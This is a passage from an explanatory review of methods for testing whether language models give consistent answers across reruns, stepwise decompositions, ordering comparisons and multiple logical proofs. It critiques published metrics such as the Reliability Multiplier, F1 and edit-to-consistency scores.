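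In a smaller experiment with three temperatures, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. This seems to conflict with the account in *M-GATE*, but the tasks differ. Many of the strategies make a series of calls to the model, and an early difference can affect everything after it. Thomas and Thomas, by contrast, found almost no variation at temperature 0 when a model had to answer with a single word. Testers therefore have to measure the variation on their own prompts.

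ReasonBENCH tracks the score of a whole run and leaves variation within single problems to later work, so it doesn't supply a number to subtract from a path-consistency result. A model's score can stay stable even when many of its answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At temperature 0.7, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B averaged 52.0% with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just 25% of the questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 96%. The nine-out-of-ten threshold is lenient, because one different answer among ten means that 20% of the possible pairs disagree.

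Differences in text are a poor measure of differences in answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs at temperature 0 were distinct texts, but two distinct texts can both give the answer "Canberra".

To use reruns as a baseline, let $p_a$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to one question, and $q_a$ the probability that it gives $a$ to the other. The expected disagreement between the routes is

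$$D = 1 - \sum_a p_a q_a.$$

The expected rerun disagreement, averaged over the two questions, is

$$W = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_a p_a^2 + \sum_a q_a^2\Big).$$

Subtracting gives

$$D - W = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2.$$

The difference between route disagreement and rerun disagreement is zero if the model has the same spread of answers on both routes, and positive otherwise. Suppose it answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time on both routes. The routes disagree 18% of the time, but so do reruns of either question, so there is no sign that the route matters. If the proportions are reversed on the second route, the routes disagree 82% of the time while rerun disagreement is still 18%, so the difference is 64 percentage points.

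A tester might ask each question five times, which gives 25 comparisons between the routes and 10 within each question. The estimated excess can be slightly negative by chance for a single item, so testers should average it over many items. Each repeat must also be a newly generated answer. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because a hidden cache might return a stored one. A positive excess could come from a missing fact or just from the wording. Adding a paraphrase of each question helps to estimate the part due to wording.

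### Deciding whether two answers match

All these scores depend on deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and comparing strings exactly is too strict. For names, dates and numbers, the tester can ask for the answer alone, remove differences in punctuation and capitals, and use a list of accepted aliases. Mapping each answer to one fixed entry, such as a Wikidata item, is safer than judging pairs separately, because a judge might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

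Multiple choice avoids most of this, which is why Pinhanez and colleagues used it. But two random guesses among four options match 25% of the time, and the options may give away the answer. If the order of the options changes, the tester must compare the chosen options, not their letters. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B's answers agreed 96% of the time with stray spaces but 10% of the time with shuffled options. That is lower than guessing should give, so how the letters were matched may have contributed.

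For longer answers, testers often use a second model as a judge. The judge can label a difference in detail as a contradiction, miss a real contradiction between two similar sentences, or give a different verdict on a rerun. Potatmitis and colleagues used o3-mini to grade one of their six tasks and acknowledge that some of the variation in that task's results may come from the grader.

Small error rates matter when disagreement is rare. Suppose 10% of pairs really disagree, and the judge wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs and overlooks 5% of real disagreements. The measured rate is $0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 14\%$. If $f$ is the rate of false alarms and $m$ the rate of misses, the corrected figure is

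$$\frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - f - m},$$

which returns 10% here. To estimate $f$ and $m$, someone has to label a random sample of pairs by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge should see only the question's subject and the two answers, since a reference answer may tempt it to grade correctness and call "Athens" and "Sydney" the same because both are wrong.

### Putting an interval on the result

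The 45 pairs from ten questions about Australia's capital aren't independent, because each answer appears in nine pairs and all ten questions share a last hop. If a test of 50 conclusions, with 45 pairs for each, finds 80% agreement, treating all 2,250 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about ±1.7 points. The margin would be about ±11 points if the pairs for each conclusion always agreed or disagreed together, and the actual margin is somewhere between the two.

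The *bootstrap* deals with this by resampling whole conclusions:

1. From the 50 conclusions, draw 50 at random, with repeats allowed.
2. For each one drawn, keep all its routes and all its reruns.
3. Compute the score on this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The tester should put conclusions that depend on the same fact into one group and draw whole groups. To compare two models, the tester scores both on each draw and records the difference.

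Thomas and Thomas resample theorems, which corresponds to resampling conclusions here. Potatmitis and colleagues resample runs, so their intervals show how much a score would vary if someone repeated the same test. Resampling conclusions shows how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind, so a general claim about a model's path consistency requires intervals computed this way.

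For a score around 75%, Thomas and Thomas estimate a margin of ±18 points with 20 theorems, ±12 with 50, ±8 with 100 and ±6 with 200. With 50 theorems they could separate Haiku from the other models, but not GPT-4o from Sonnet. The bootstrap fails if a test finds no disagreement, because every resampled set then has none either. In that case, a common rule of thumb is to set the upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 3 divided by the number of independent conclusions, so 50 conclusions without a disagreement are still compatible with a true rate of 6%.

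## Comparing a single question with its separate steps

A direct question and its stepwise version rely on the same chain of facts, so the tester doesn't have to find a second one. Chen and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 with an example about films. Suppose a model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best movie of 2022. It should then give the same answer, 2 hours and 19 minutes, to "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" and "What is the runtime of *Everything Everywhere All At Once*?" Chen and colleagues call a model that passes this kind of check *compositionally consistent*.

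Their full definition combines two checks: whether the model's answer to the inner step is correct, and whether its two final answers match. The film question is hard to score on the inner step, since people disagree about the best movie, but the Olympic question works well:

| Host the model names | Direct answer | Stepwise answer | Final answers match? | Verdict under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
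| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | yes | consistent |
| Australia | Sydney | Canberra | no | inconsistent |
| Greece | Athens | Athens | yes | inconsistent |
| Greece | Canberra | Athens | no | not counted |

Chen and colleagues leave out the case in which both checks fail, because the two final questions are then no longer equivalent. If a model names Greece as the host, its last step is to answer "What is the capital of Greece?" "Athens" is correct there and doesn't contradict "Canberra" as the capital of another country. But the two answers still imply different hosts, so a path-consistency test counts this case as a disagreement. More oddly, the definition labels the "Athens, Athens" case inconsistent even though both answers reflect the same mistake.

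The researchers tested GPT-4 and several versions of GPT-3 between August 2022 and June 2023, so the results describe older models. One task used 400 nested arithmetic expressions, such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). The model solved each part separately, and the researchers put its answer back into the expression, for example replacing (2 × 3) with 6 to get 6 + (6 / 2). The other task used 400 questions about US geography from a dataset called GeoQuery, which the model had to translate into database queries. The researchers checked whether the translation of a phrase like "city with the most population" was correct and reappeared in the translation of the whole question.

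Even the best models, GPT-4 and a late GPT-3 called davinci-003, were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% on GeoQuery. The GeoQuery figure is an upper limit because the check was a lenient one. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model had solved the inner part correctly but still gave two different final answers. (The paper also covers *hypothetical consistency*, a model's ability to predict its own response to another prompt.)

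### One plan, carried out in three ways

Madhwal and colleagues made the same comparison in February 2026 with factual questions and much stronger models. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), one with 32 billion, two with about 70 billion, and three commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 1,433 questions come from six multi-hop datasets, and the models answered them closed-book. Each question has a fixed plan, written as a short program, which the researchers checked by hand. One question is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Its plan has three steps:

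1. Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. What is the capital city of each?
3. Which of those capitals is the northernmost?

In the *Direct* version, the model sees only the original question. In the *Assistive* version, it receives the whole plan and fills in all the steps in one response. In the *Incremental* version, it answers each step in a separate request, with its earlier answers filled in but without the original question. In a final request, it answers the original question from the completed chain.

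A model might list the six countries that founded the European Economic Community in 1957: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Berlin is slightly further north than Amsterdam, so the answer is Germany. A model that uses West Germany's old capital, Bonn, instead of Berlin will answer the Netherlands. The plan is the same in all three versions, so Madhwal and colleagues attribute any disagreement to the model's knowledge or to how it carries out the plan.

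There is a third possibility because the question is ambiguous. The European Union itself dates from 1993, when it had twelve members, including Denmark, and Copenhagen is further north than Berlin. A model could answer "Germany" directly and "Denmark" in steps without getting any fact wrong.

Two of their published examples of disagreement have similar problems. One asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. In its chain of steps, GPT-5.1 gave Lahore, in the Pakistani province, as the city, but the reference answer of 310 km² fits Ludhiana, in the Indian state. The other asks for the tallest building in California. The reference answer is the Wilshire Grand Center, which is right only if its spire counts, since the Salesforce Tower has a higher roof. The researchers removed 55 of the original 1,488 questions for ambiguity and other faults, but some faulty questions evidently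 remain.

### Accuracy and agreement

Working in steps helped the smaller models a great deal and the commercial ones not at all. The table gives simple averages over the six datasets, calculated from the published results:

| Models | Direct accuracy | Change with Assistive | Change with Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 billion parameters | 20% | +10 points | +9 points |
| 32 billion | 24% | +12 points | +9 points |
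| About 70 billion | 36% | +11 points | +12 points |
| Commercial | 69% | −1 point | −3 points |

The largest gain was on Bamboogle, a set of 123 short two-hop questions, where Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 31.7% to 61.0% with the Incremental version. But GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points with the same version on MuSiQue, the hardest of the six sets. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already internalized the chains of reasoning, so an explicit plan adds nothing.

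This may be right, but the groups differ in more than size. GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the steps privately before giving its "Direct" answer. Experiments in *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this matters. They tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates, keeping only questions for which the model reliably recalled every fact and answered every sub-question correctly. The models still often failed the full question, but letting them write out their reasoning cut these failures by a factor of three to five. The Assistive prompts of Madhwal and colleagues also included a few worked examples, while the Direct prompts had none, so some of the smaller models' gain may come from the examples.

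Agreement between the Direct answer and the answer in steps also rose with model size. It was mostly between 10% and 40% for the 8-billion-parameter models. For GPT-5.1, it was above 92% on Mintaka, an easier set, but on MuSiQue it was 64.9% with the Assistive version and 59.7% with the Incremental one. Agreement on MuSiQue was even lower for the two Gemini models. These rates compare single answers without measuring how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the steps.

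### The Reliability Multiplier

Madhwal and colleagues measure whether agreement between the two versions makes an answer more trustworthy for a user who doesn't know the right one. Their *Reliability Multiplier* divides the number of correct Direct answers on which the versions agree by the number on which they don't. It is 42 for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but often near or below 1 for the smallest models. They conclude that agreement becomes a stronger sign of correctness as models grow.

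The multiplier can't support that conclusion, because it rises with the agreement rate even if agreement is worthless as a sign. Take a model that agrees with itself on 90 of 100 questions and is right half the time whether it agrees or not. It has 45 correct answers in the first group and 5 in the second, so its multiplier is 9. In general, if $c$ is the agreement rate, and $a_{\text{agree}}$ and $a_{\text{differ}}$ are the Direct accuracies in the two groups, then

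$$\mathrm{RM} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{a_{\text{agree}}}{a_{\text{differ}}}.$$

Only the second fraction shows whether agreement is informative. It can be recovered from the published accuracies, agreement rates and multipliers:

| Model, dataset and version | Agreement rate | Multiplier | Accuracy when answers agree | Accuracy when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, FRAMES, Incremental | 13% | 0.5 | about 31% | about 9% |
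| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle, Assistive | 48% | 10.2 | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue, Incremental | 60% | 3.2 | 69% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1, Mintaka, Assistive | 94% | 42.0 | 90% | 31% |

GPT-5.1's multiplier on Mintaka is over 80 times Mistral's on FRAMES, yet in both cases a Direct answer is about three times as likely to be right when the two versions agree as when they disagree. With the Assistive version, GPT-5.1's multiplier ranges from 5.3 to 42 across the six datasets, while the ratio of the two accuracies stays between 2.5 and 2.9. For the three smallest models, the ratio ranges from about 2.4 to 18. These higher ratios don't prove that agreement is more informative for small models, since the ratio can't be as high for an accurate model. But agreement is clearly a useful sign for the small models too, even where the multiplier is below 1.

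The correlation between accuracy and agreement, which reaches 0.98, is no better evidence. Each data point is one model's result on one dataset, so the correlation doesn't show which individual answers to trust. A model that knows more will also give matching answers more often, for the reasons given earlier about agreement baselines.

### Refusing when the answers differ

Madhwal and colleagues also turn the comparison into a rule for refusing to answer, which they call *disagreement-based abstention*. If the Direct answer and the answer in steps differ, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, it gives the Direct answer.

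On MuSiQue, about 130 of GPT-5.1's 282 Direct answers were wrong. When all 282 are compared with the model's Incremental answers, the rule rejects about 114, of which roughly 78 are wrong and 36 right. Accuracy rises from 54% on all the questions to 69% on those that remain, but the rule still accepts some 52 wrong answers because the model gave the same answer in both versions.

The rule's *precision* is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, its *recall* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and *F1* combines the two. F1 has a flaw much like the multiplier's, since a rule can score well without telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B is wrong on 88% of the FRAMES questions, so rejecting every answer would give an F1 of 0.94. Disagreement-based abstention scores 0.93 or 0.94, depending on the version. On MuSiQue, rejecting every GPT-5.1 answer would give an F1 of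 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for disagreement-based abstention.

*AUROC* avoids this problem. For an accept-or-reject rule, it is the average of the share of wrong answers the rule rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. If disagreement were unrelated to correctness, a rule that rejected 10% of the answers would reject 10% of the wrong ones and accept 90% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.5. A rule that rejected 90% would also get 0.5. On FRAMES, Qwen3-8B's AUROC is 0.73 or 0.74, so the rule separates right from wrong answers better than chance there, although you can't tell this from its F1.

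By this measure, the rule usually beats two methods that use less compute. One follows the Direct answer with "Are you sure?" and rejects the answer if the reply is no. The other puts 15 example questions in the prompt, four of them answered "I don't know", to show the model when to refuse. Madhwal and colleagues highlight GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B, which gives 18 combinations of model and dataset. In 16 of them, the Assistive and Incremental rules both had a higher AUROC than either of the other methods.

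The clearest exception is GPT-5.1 on CRAG, a set of 163 multi-hop questions, where "Are you sure?" scored 0.74 and the two rules scored only 0.67 and 0.65. Madhwal and colleagues explain that the model can repeat the same wrong answer in every version. Rejecting an answer if it failed either the "Are you sure?" check or the Assistive comparison raised the score to 0.81.

The comparison with repeated sampling is closer. The researchers collected seven Direct answers to each question and used the size of the largest matching group as a confidence score. Averaged over three datasets, this score's AUROC was 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B, well below the Assistive rule's 0.81. The Assistive rule led by only 0.02 and 0.03 for the two Qwen3 models, and sampling did better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in this comparison, by 0.76 to 0.73. Sampling has some advantage here because its score is graded,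 while the Assistive rule gives only a yes or no.

The rule also requires a plan for each question. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the plans itself, 103 of the 120 that the researchers checked by hand were valid. In total, the rule uses between five and six times as many tokens as a Direct answer, slightly fewer than repeated sampling. "Are you sure?" uses only about a quarter more than a Direct answer.

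A user can't tell from a disagreement which answer to keep, and both may be wrong. Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in 67% of GPT-5.1's disagreements, but their tables suggest a lower figure. On Mintaka, the percentages in their breakdown of disagreements fit a total of 47 questions, although the Direct and Assistive answers differed on only 19. Including questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice would explain the larger total. Over all six datasets, the breakdown fits 471 questions, but the agreement rates imply about 282 disagreements. One answer was right in about 155 of these, so both were wrong in roughly 45%.

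### A repeat with newer models

In June 2026, Bottman, Liu and Richardson ran much the same test in *Operadic consistency*. The name comes from *operads*, which describe mathematically how the output of one operation can be an input to another. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats questions as templates with blanks, so that the answer to one question can fill a blank in another. The experiments use only chains of two questions.

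Twelve models answered between 403 and 625 questions from each of four datasets, once directly and once in two steps. HotpotQA and StrategyQA were closed-book, while prompts for the other two datasets included a passage with the relevant facts. Agreement between the two answers helped predict which answers were correct, even after the researchers controlled for agreement among ten sampled solutions. Adding this signal to the agreement among three sampled solutions raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16. The researchers describe this comparison as using equal numbers of model calls because each signal takes three, but the combined score needs both signals and therefore six calls.

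Their examples show how splitting a question into steps can change it. One question was which mythology the birthplace of the ancient sculptor Eutychides is part of. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Greek mythology" directly. In steps, it correctly named the city of Sicyon, but the next question was only "What is Sicyon a part of?", with no mention of mythology, and it answered "Corinthia", the surrounding region. Both answers are reasonable. In another example, the steps go from *Gone with the Wind* to its female star, Vivien Leigh, and then to her husband. She married twice, so the last step has two correct answers.

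The paper also covers five models that reason at length before answering, including the 2026 open models GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. For these models, the two steps came from the model's own reasoning on the question. Each model answered only about 100 questions per dataset, and StrategyQA was the only closed-book set. On StrategyQA, adding the comparison improved AUROC by 0.050 over three sampled answers and by 0.012 over ten. The second improvement has a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.032, so it could be zero. StrategyQA's answers are also only "yes" or "no", so two random guesses agree half the time. So far, there is little closed-book evidence that the steps add much to repeated sampling for models like these. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat with the leading commercial models released this year.

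### The facts stay the same

Chen, Madhwal, Bottman and their colleagues all change how a model carries out one chain, but not which facts the chain uses. Their comparisons therefore can't expose a false belief that both versions rely on, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia.

No published closed-book study seems to systematically compare answers reached through different bridge entities, although a few experiments come close. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), 13 models answer questions about the same fact under different names for its subject. Even the strong models sometimes change their answer, and abbreviations and alternative names cause more trouble than small changes in spelling. Some models fail with the title that Wikipedia uses but succeed with another name. Like the Olympic and Uluru questions, the experiment varies how a question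 identifies its subject, but it does so with different names rather than different facts.

An older experiment, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), compares a model's responses to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" and "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Both prompts require knowing who Stevie Wonder's mother is, but the second also requires knowing that he sang "Superstition". The researchers supply his name in the first prompt, whereas in a stepwise question the model would have to find it.

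The swap experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, described earlier, uses two different facts that lead to the same bridge entity, but it doesn't compare the model's answers to two complete questions.

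## Testing order, position, kinship and logical proofs

Questions about order make it easy to compare a direct answer with one inferred through a third item. Suppose a model answers that film A came out before film B, and B before film C. These answers imply that A came out before C, so they contradict a direct answer that A came out after C. In a set of 20 films, any of the other 18 could take the place of B, giving up to 18 inferred answers to check against the direct one.

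A program can check all this because the relations combine by fixed rules. If A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C, and a father's father is a grandfather. As with the commuting diagram for mothers, these rules hold whichever items the tester picks.

Some combinations of relations don't determine the answer. If A and C both came out before B, either A or C could be the earlier one. If one town is northeast of a second, and the second is northwest of a third, the first must be north of the third but could be east or west of it. A tester can avoid this problem by treating north–south and east–west as two separate orders.

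### Scoring a set of comparisons

Lin and colleagues ran this kind of test in June 2025 on 12 models, using sets of 11 to 51 objects. They asked about every pair in both directions ("Is A before or after B?" and "Is B before or after A?"), so 20 objects required 380 questions and 51 required 2,550. The model makes one comparison at a time, and a program then joins the answers into routes.

The program draws an arrow from A to B whenever the model puts A first. If the answers are consistent, the objects can stand in a line with every arrow pointing forward. A cycle makes this impossible. Suppose a model gives three answers about three events:

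- A is before B.
- B is before C.
- C is before A.

Every ordering of the events contradicts at least one of the three answers. The order A, B, C contradicts only the last answer, so reversing that answer makes all three consistent, and the *edit-to-consistency score* is 1/3.

That calculation assumes one question per pair. Lin and colleagues ask two but still divide by the number of pairs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{answers to reverse}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

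If the model repeats the same cycle when asked in the other direction, two of its six answers must change, and the score is 2/3, or 67%. The published percentages are therefore twice the share of answers that would have to change.

This also affects what counts as a bad score. A model that always answers "before" puts A before B and B before A, so one answer in every pair must change and the model scores 100%. By a rough calculation, random guessing on 20 objects would score about 80%. A model that gets every comparison backwards would score 0%, because its answers still form a consistent order, in reverse.

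The "always before" model also shows that a high score can come from something other than a failure to combine facts. It contradicts itself on each pair alone, without a third object. The score counts these contradictions together with the longer cycles, so a tester interested in routes should count the two separately.

Finding the smallest number of reversals is too slow for large sets, so the program ranks the objects by how many arrows point at them and counts the answers that conflict with this ranking. Another ranking might conflict with fewer answers, so the score is an upper limit on the smallest number of reversals.

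### Dates and US geography

Three of the closed-book sets have 20 objects each: artworks released between 2000 and 2009, historical figures such as the medieval poet Wace, and recent figures such as Steve Jobs. The other two contain 20 US cities and 51 states (apparently counting the District of Columbia). The prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In the table, which rounds the scores to whole percentages, the geography columns give east–west first and north–south second:

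| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | US cities | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 14 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 15 | 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| o1-mini | 22 | 37 | 14 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 26 | 27 | 82 / 26 | 88 / 24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23 | 56 | 50 | 84 / 18 | 74 / 21 |
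| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 | 56 | 32 | 38 / 23 | 35 / 29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 61 | 50 | 63 / 44 | 58 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56 | 84 | 64 | 82 / 59 | 90 / 69 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60 | 67 | 64 | 63 / 64 | 69 / 71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 | 57 | 63 | 75 / 75 | 80 / 79 |

The best models were nearly consistent on geography and recent figures, but less so on older ones. This fits the idea that models are less consistent when they lack knowledge. Nobody knows exactly when Wace was born, so a model may assume one birth year in one comparison and a different year in the next. The artworks present a similar difficulty, because some of the 20 works must share a year if they all come from the same ten years.

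Lin and colleagues read through some of the contradictions and found three main causes. Sometimes the model dated the same event differently in different answers. Some models were biased toward one answer, such as "before". In other cases, a model analyzed B first and then A, but did not reverse the relation in its final sentence. Many models also made mistakes with negative longitudes, for example when comparing −82° with −91°, which helps explain why Llama-3-8B did much worse on east–west than on north–south.

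The scores for Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025, are harder to believe. On US geography it did about as badly as guessing. It also failed when the prompt supplied coordinates and it only had to compare two numbers, so I suspect a fault in the setup or in how its answers were read.

Lin and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, so the smallest scores in the table could come from normal variation between runs of the same prompt. For example, GPT-4o's 4% on artworks comes from about 8 answers out of 380.

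### Two ways to repair the answers

A program can also change a model's answers until they are consistent, a simple case of what later work calls belief-graph repair. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The graph method finds groups of objects in which arrows lead from any object to any other. Every cycle lies inside such a group, so the program can order the groups without conflict. Within each group, it ranks the objects by their arrows and reverses any arrow that points backwards. Lin and colleagues applied this method to the US states in both directions and drew maps from the resulting orders. GPT-4o's map looked roughly like the United States, while Qwen2-7B's was close to random.

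The *energy-based* method starts from a consistent order and adjusts it to fit the answers. Each object $i$ gets a position $x_i$ on a line, and each answer "$i$ is before $j$" adds a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; 1 + x_i - x_j).$$

The penalty is zero if $j$ lies at least one unit after $i$, and it grows as $j$ moves further back from that point. The program then shifts the positions in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

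Minimizing the total penalty doesn't reveal which answer in the three-event cycle is wrong. Placing A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 gives penalties of 0, 0 and 3, while placing all three at the same point gives 1, 1 and 1. No placement gives a total below 3, so breaking the tie requires answers about other events. If many of those answers put A early and C late, reversing "C is before A" gives a lower total penalty than reversing either of the other two.

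The repair therefore works when most answers are right and the errors are scattered. To test this, Lin and colleagues took the true relations between the states, reversed a random share of them and ran the energy-based method. It recovered almost the true order when few relations were reversed, and the remaining error grew roughly in proportion to the share reversed, up to about 30%.

Random reversals are a favourable case for both methods. If a model dates *Life of Pi* to 2009 instead of 2001, it will misplace the book in many comparisons, but the errors will all be consistent with the wrong date. These answers contain no cycle, so neither method changes them. The energy-based method can also fail when a model's answers are close to random. For DeepSeek-V2-16B on recent figures, it produced an order that conflicted with 213 of the 380 answers, while the reverse order would have conflicted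 with only 167.

In a further experiment, the program received some true comparisons and deduced others from them. To correct GPT-4o's east–west order of the states, which covers 1,275 pairs, it needed 14 true comparisons and deduced only 3 corrections from them. For o1-mini's north–south order, it needed 40 and deduced 47. So once a model is nearly right, most of the correction has to come from outside knowledge.

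Teaching the model the facts didn't reliably help either. After extra training on dates and coordinates, Llama-3-8B could state the location of every city in the set, up from 85%, but its inconsistency on city comparisons rose slightly, from about 30% to 33%. Qwen2-7B also learned facts and became less consistent on all five sets. (The "before" scores in this experiment don't match the main results, so only the direction of the changes is worth much.)

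### When the prompt supplies the facts

Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that supply the facts in the prompt, one using a map of 20 fictional places and the other a family tree of 11 people. The prompt determines every correct answer, so their formula gives an error rate and no longer measures disagreement between routes. A model that was wrong in a perfectly consistent way would still get a bad score.

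The map test gives the same information in three forms. The prompt can list each object's coordinates, or its distance and direction from one central object, or only its distance and direction from the previous object on a list. In the last form, the model has to add up all the relations between two objects, seven on average. The table again gives east–west first:

| Model | Coordinates | Central object | Chained relations | Family tree |
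|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 26 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 73 / 72 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 30 | 62 / 44 | 76 / 77 | 69 |

GPT-4o's error rate rose from zero with coordinates to about 73% with chained relations. The three models above it, all trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. The facts were always in the prompt, so the additional errors must come from combining them.

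The size of the increase is less certain. Guessing between east and west gives an error rate of 50%, so GPT-4o's 73% would be much worse than guessing. The formula for this case divides by all 380 questions, but most of the published map figures are exact fractions of 190, the number of pairs. If Lin and colleagues divided by 190 here too, GPT-4o's real error rate was about 36%.

The family tree has four generations. The prompt states ten relations, such as "Z is the son of Y" and "E is the husband of F", and the model chooses from a list of words that includes "aunt", "nephew-in-law" and "great-grandpa". Most errors involved in-laws or a person's gender. For example, DeepSeek-R1 labeled the same person as both the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X.

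All the family-tree percentages fit 102 questions instead of the expected 110, probably because four pairs of relatives, such as a girl and her great-uncle, have no suitable word on the list. The ten relations don't strictly determine the remaining answers either. For example, C is the son of E, and E is the husband of F, but F could be C's stepmother. The intended tree assumes that each couple's children belong to both parents, and a test of this kind should state that in the prompt.

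### How accuracy falls along a chain

A model that must follow seven relations can make a mistake at any of them. In *DEDUCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with each added hop. They had a model turn solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K into short programs, then changed the numbers in the problems and ran the programs to get the new correct value at every step. They gave the tested model each problem with the first few steps solved and checked whether it got the right value one, two or more hops later.

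For the six models tested, including Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell by 15% to 30% between one hop and five. The number of solved steps in the prompt made little difference. A constant error rate of 4% to 9% per hop would produce about the same fall, since $0.96^4$ is 0.85 and $0.91^4$ is 0.69. The decline therefore doesn't show that later hops are harder.

Pandey and colleagues kept only the 165 of 1,000 problems that passed their checks for every model, and one check was that the model's final answer to the original problem was correct. This selection would produce near-perfect scores on the originals, and they report that every model scored 100% at every hop. They take the drop on the altered versions as a sign of memorization. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but a model that solved some problems by luck would fail some of them on a second attempt even if they were unaltered.

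The method uses a single reference solution, so a model that reaches the right value by another valid route may lose credit for skipping a step in the reference. Pandey and colleagues checked how often this happened and found that the models nearly always computed the same quantities as the reference. Testing several routes requires problems with more than one known solution.

### Several proofs of one conclusion

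Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, generate logic problems that have between 2 and 19 known proofs. In their introductory example, the conclusion is that Emma can enter a vault. She can get in with a PIN, with a fingerprint, or with a security escort, and each way relies on a different set of premises. A set $S$ is a *minimal proof* of the conclusion $G$ if

$$S \vdash G \quad \text{and} \quad S' \nvdash G \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S,$$

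where $\vdash$ means "proves". In other words, the premises are enough, and removing any of them breaks the proof. The escort route uses just two premises and fails without either one.

The generator works backwards, much like a tester writing a path-consistency item:

1. It starts with a conclusion and picks one of seven basic forms of argument, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q".
2. It creates the premises that this form needs, then derives some of those from further premises until the chain is long enough.
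3. It picks an intermediate conclusion and builds another derivation for it, which creates an alternative proof. It can repeat this several times.
4. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, turns the symbols into a story in ordinary English.
5. Prover9, a program that proves logical statements, checks that each step follows, that the premises lead to the conclusion, and that the premises don't contradict each other.

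Prover9 confirms that the listed proofs work, but these checks don't rule out unlisted ones. Wu and colleagues rely on the generator to prevent unlisted proofs by giving every new premise a fresh symbol, so that two branches can't connect by accident.

The test has 900 problems, and the proofs average about six steps. A model receives the premises and the conclusion and has to write as many different proofs as it can. Another model translates each step into symbols for Prover9 to check, a procedure that matched expert judgments on 95% of proofs. These are some of the results for the 16 models:

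| Model | Problems with a valid proof | Written proofs that are valid | Known proofs found | Found when there are 2–4 | Found when there are 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91% | 77% | 46% | 59% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88% | 77% | 40% | 54% | 26% |
| o3 | 58% | 51% | 18% | 28% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 4% |

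Even Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which found a valid proof for nearly every problem, missed 40% of the known proofs. GPT-5.1 did surprisingly badly. Wu and colleagues list it among the general models, so it probably ran with little or no private reasoning. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-235B found a valid proof for just 30% of the problems. Proofs usually failed because a step didn't follow from its premises or lacked a premise it needed. Models often invented an intermediate claim to connect the premises to the required conclusion.

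However, a model that misses a proof hasn't contradicted itself. The prompt states that Emma can enter the vault, so every proof the model writes has that conclusion, whether or not the model could have reached it unaided. LogicGraph measures how well a model searches for routes to a conclusion, while a path-consistency test supplies the routes and compares the model's verdicts.

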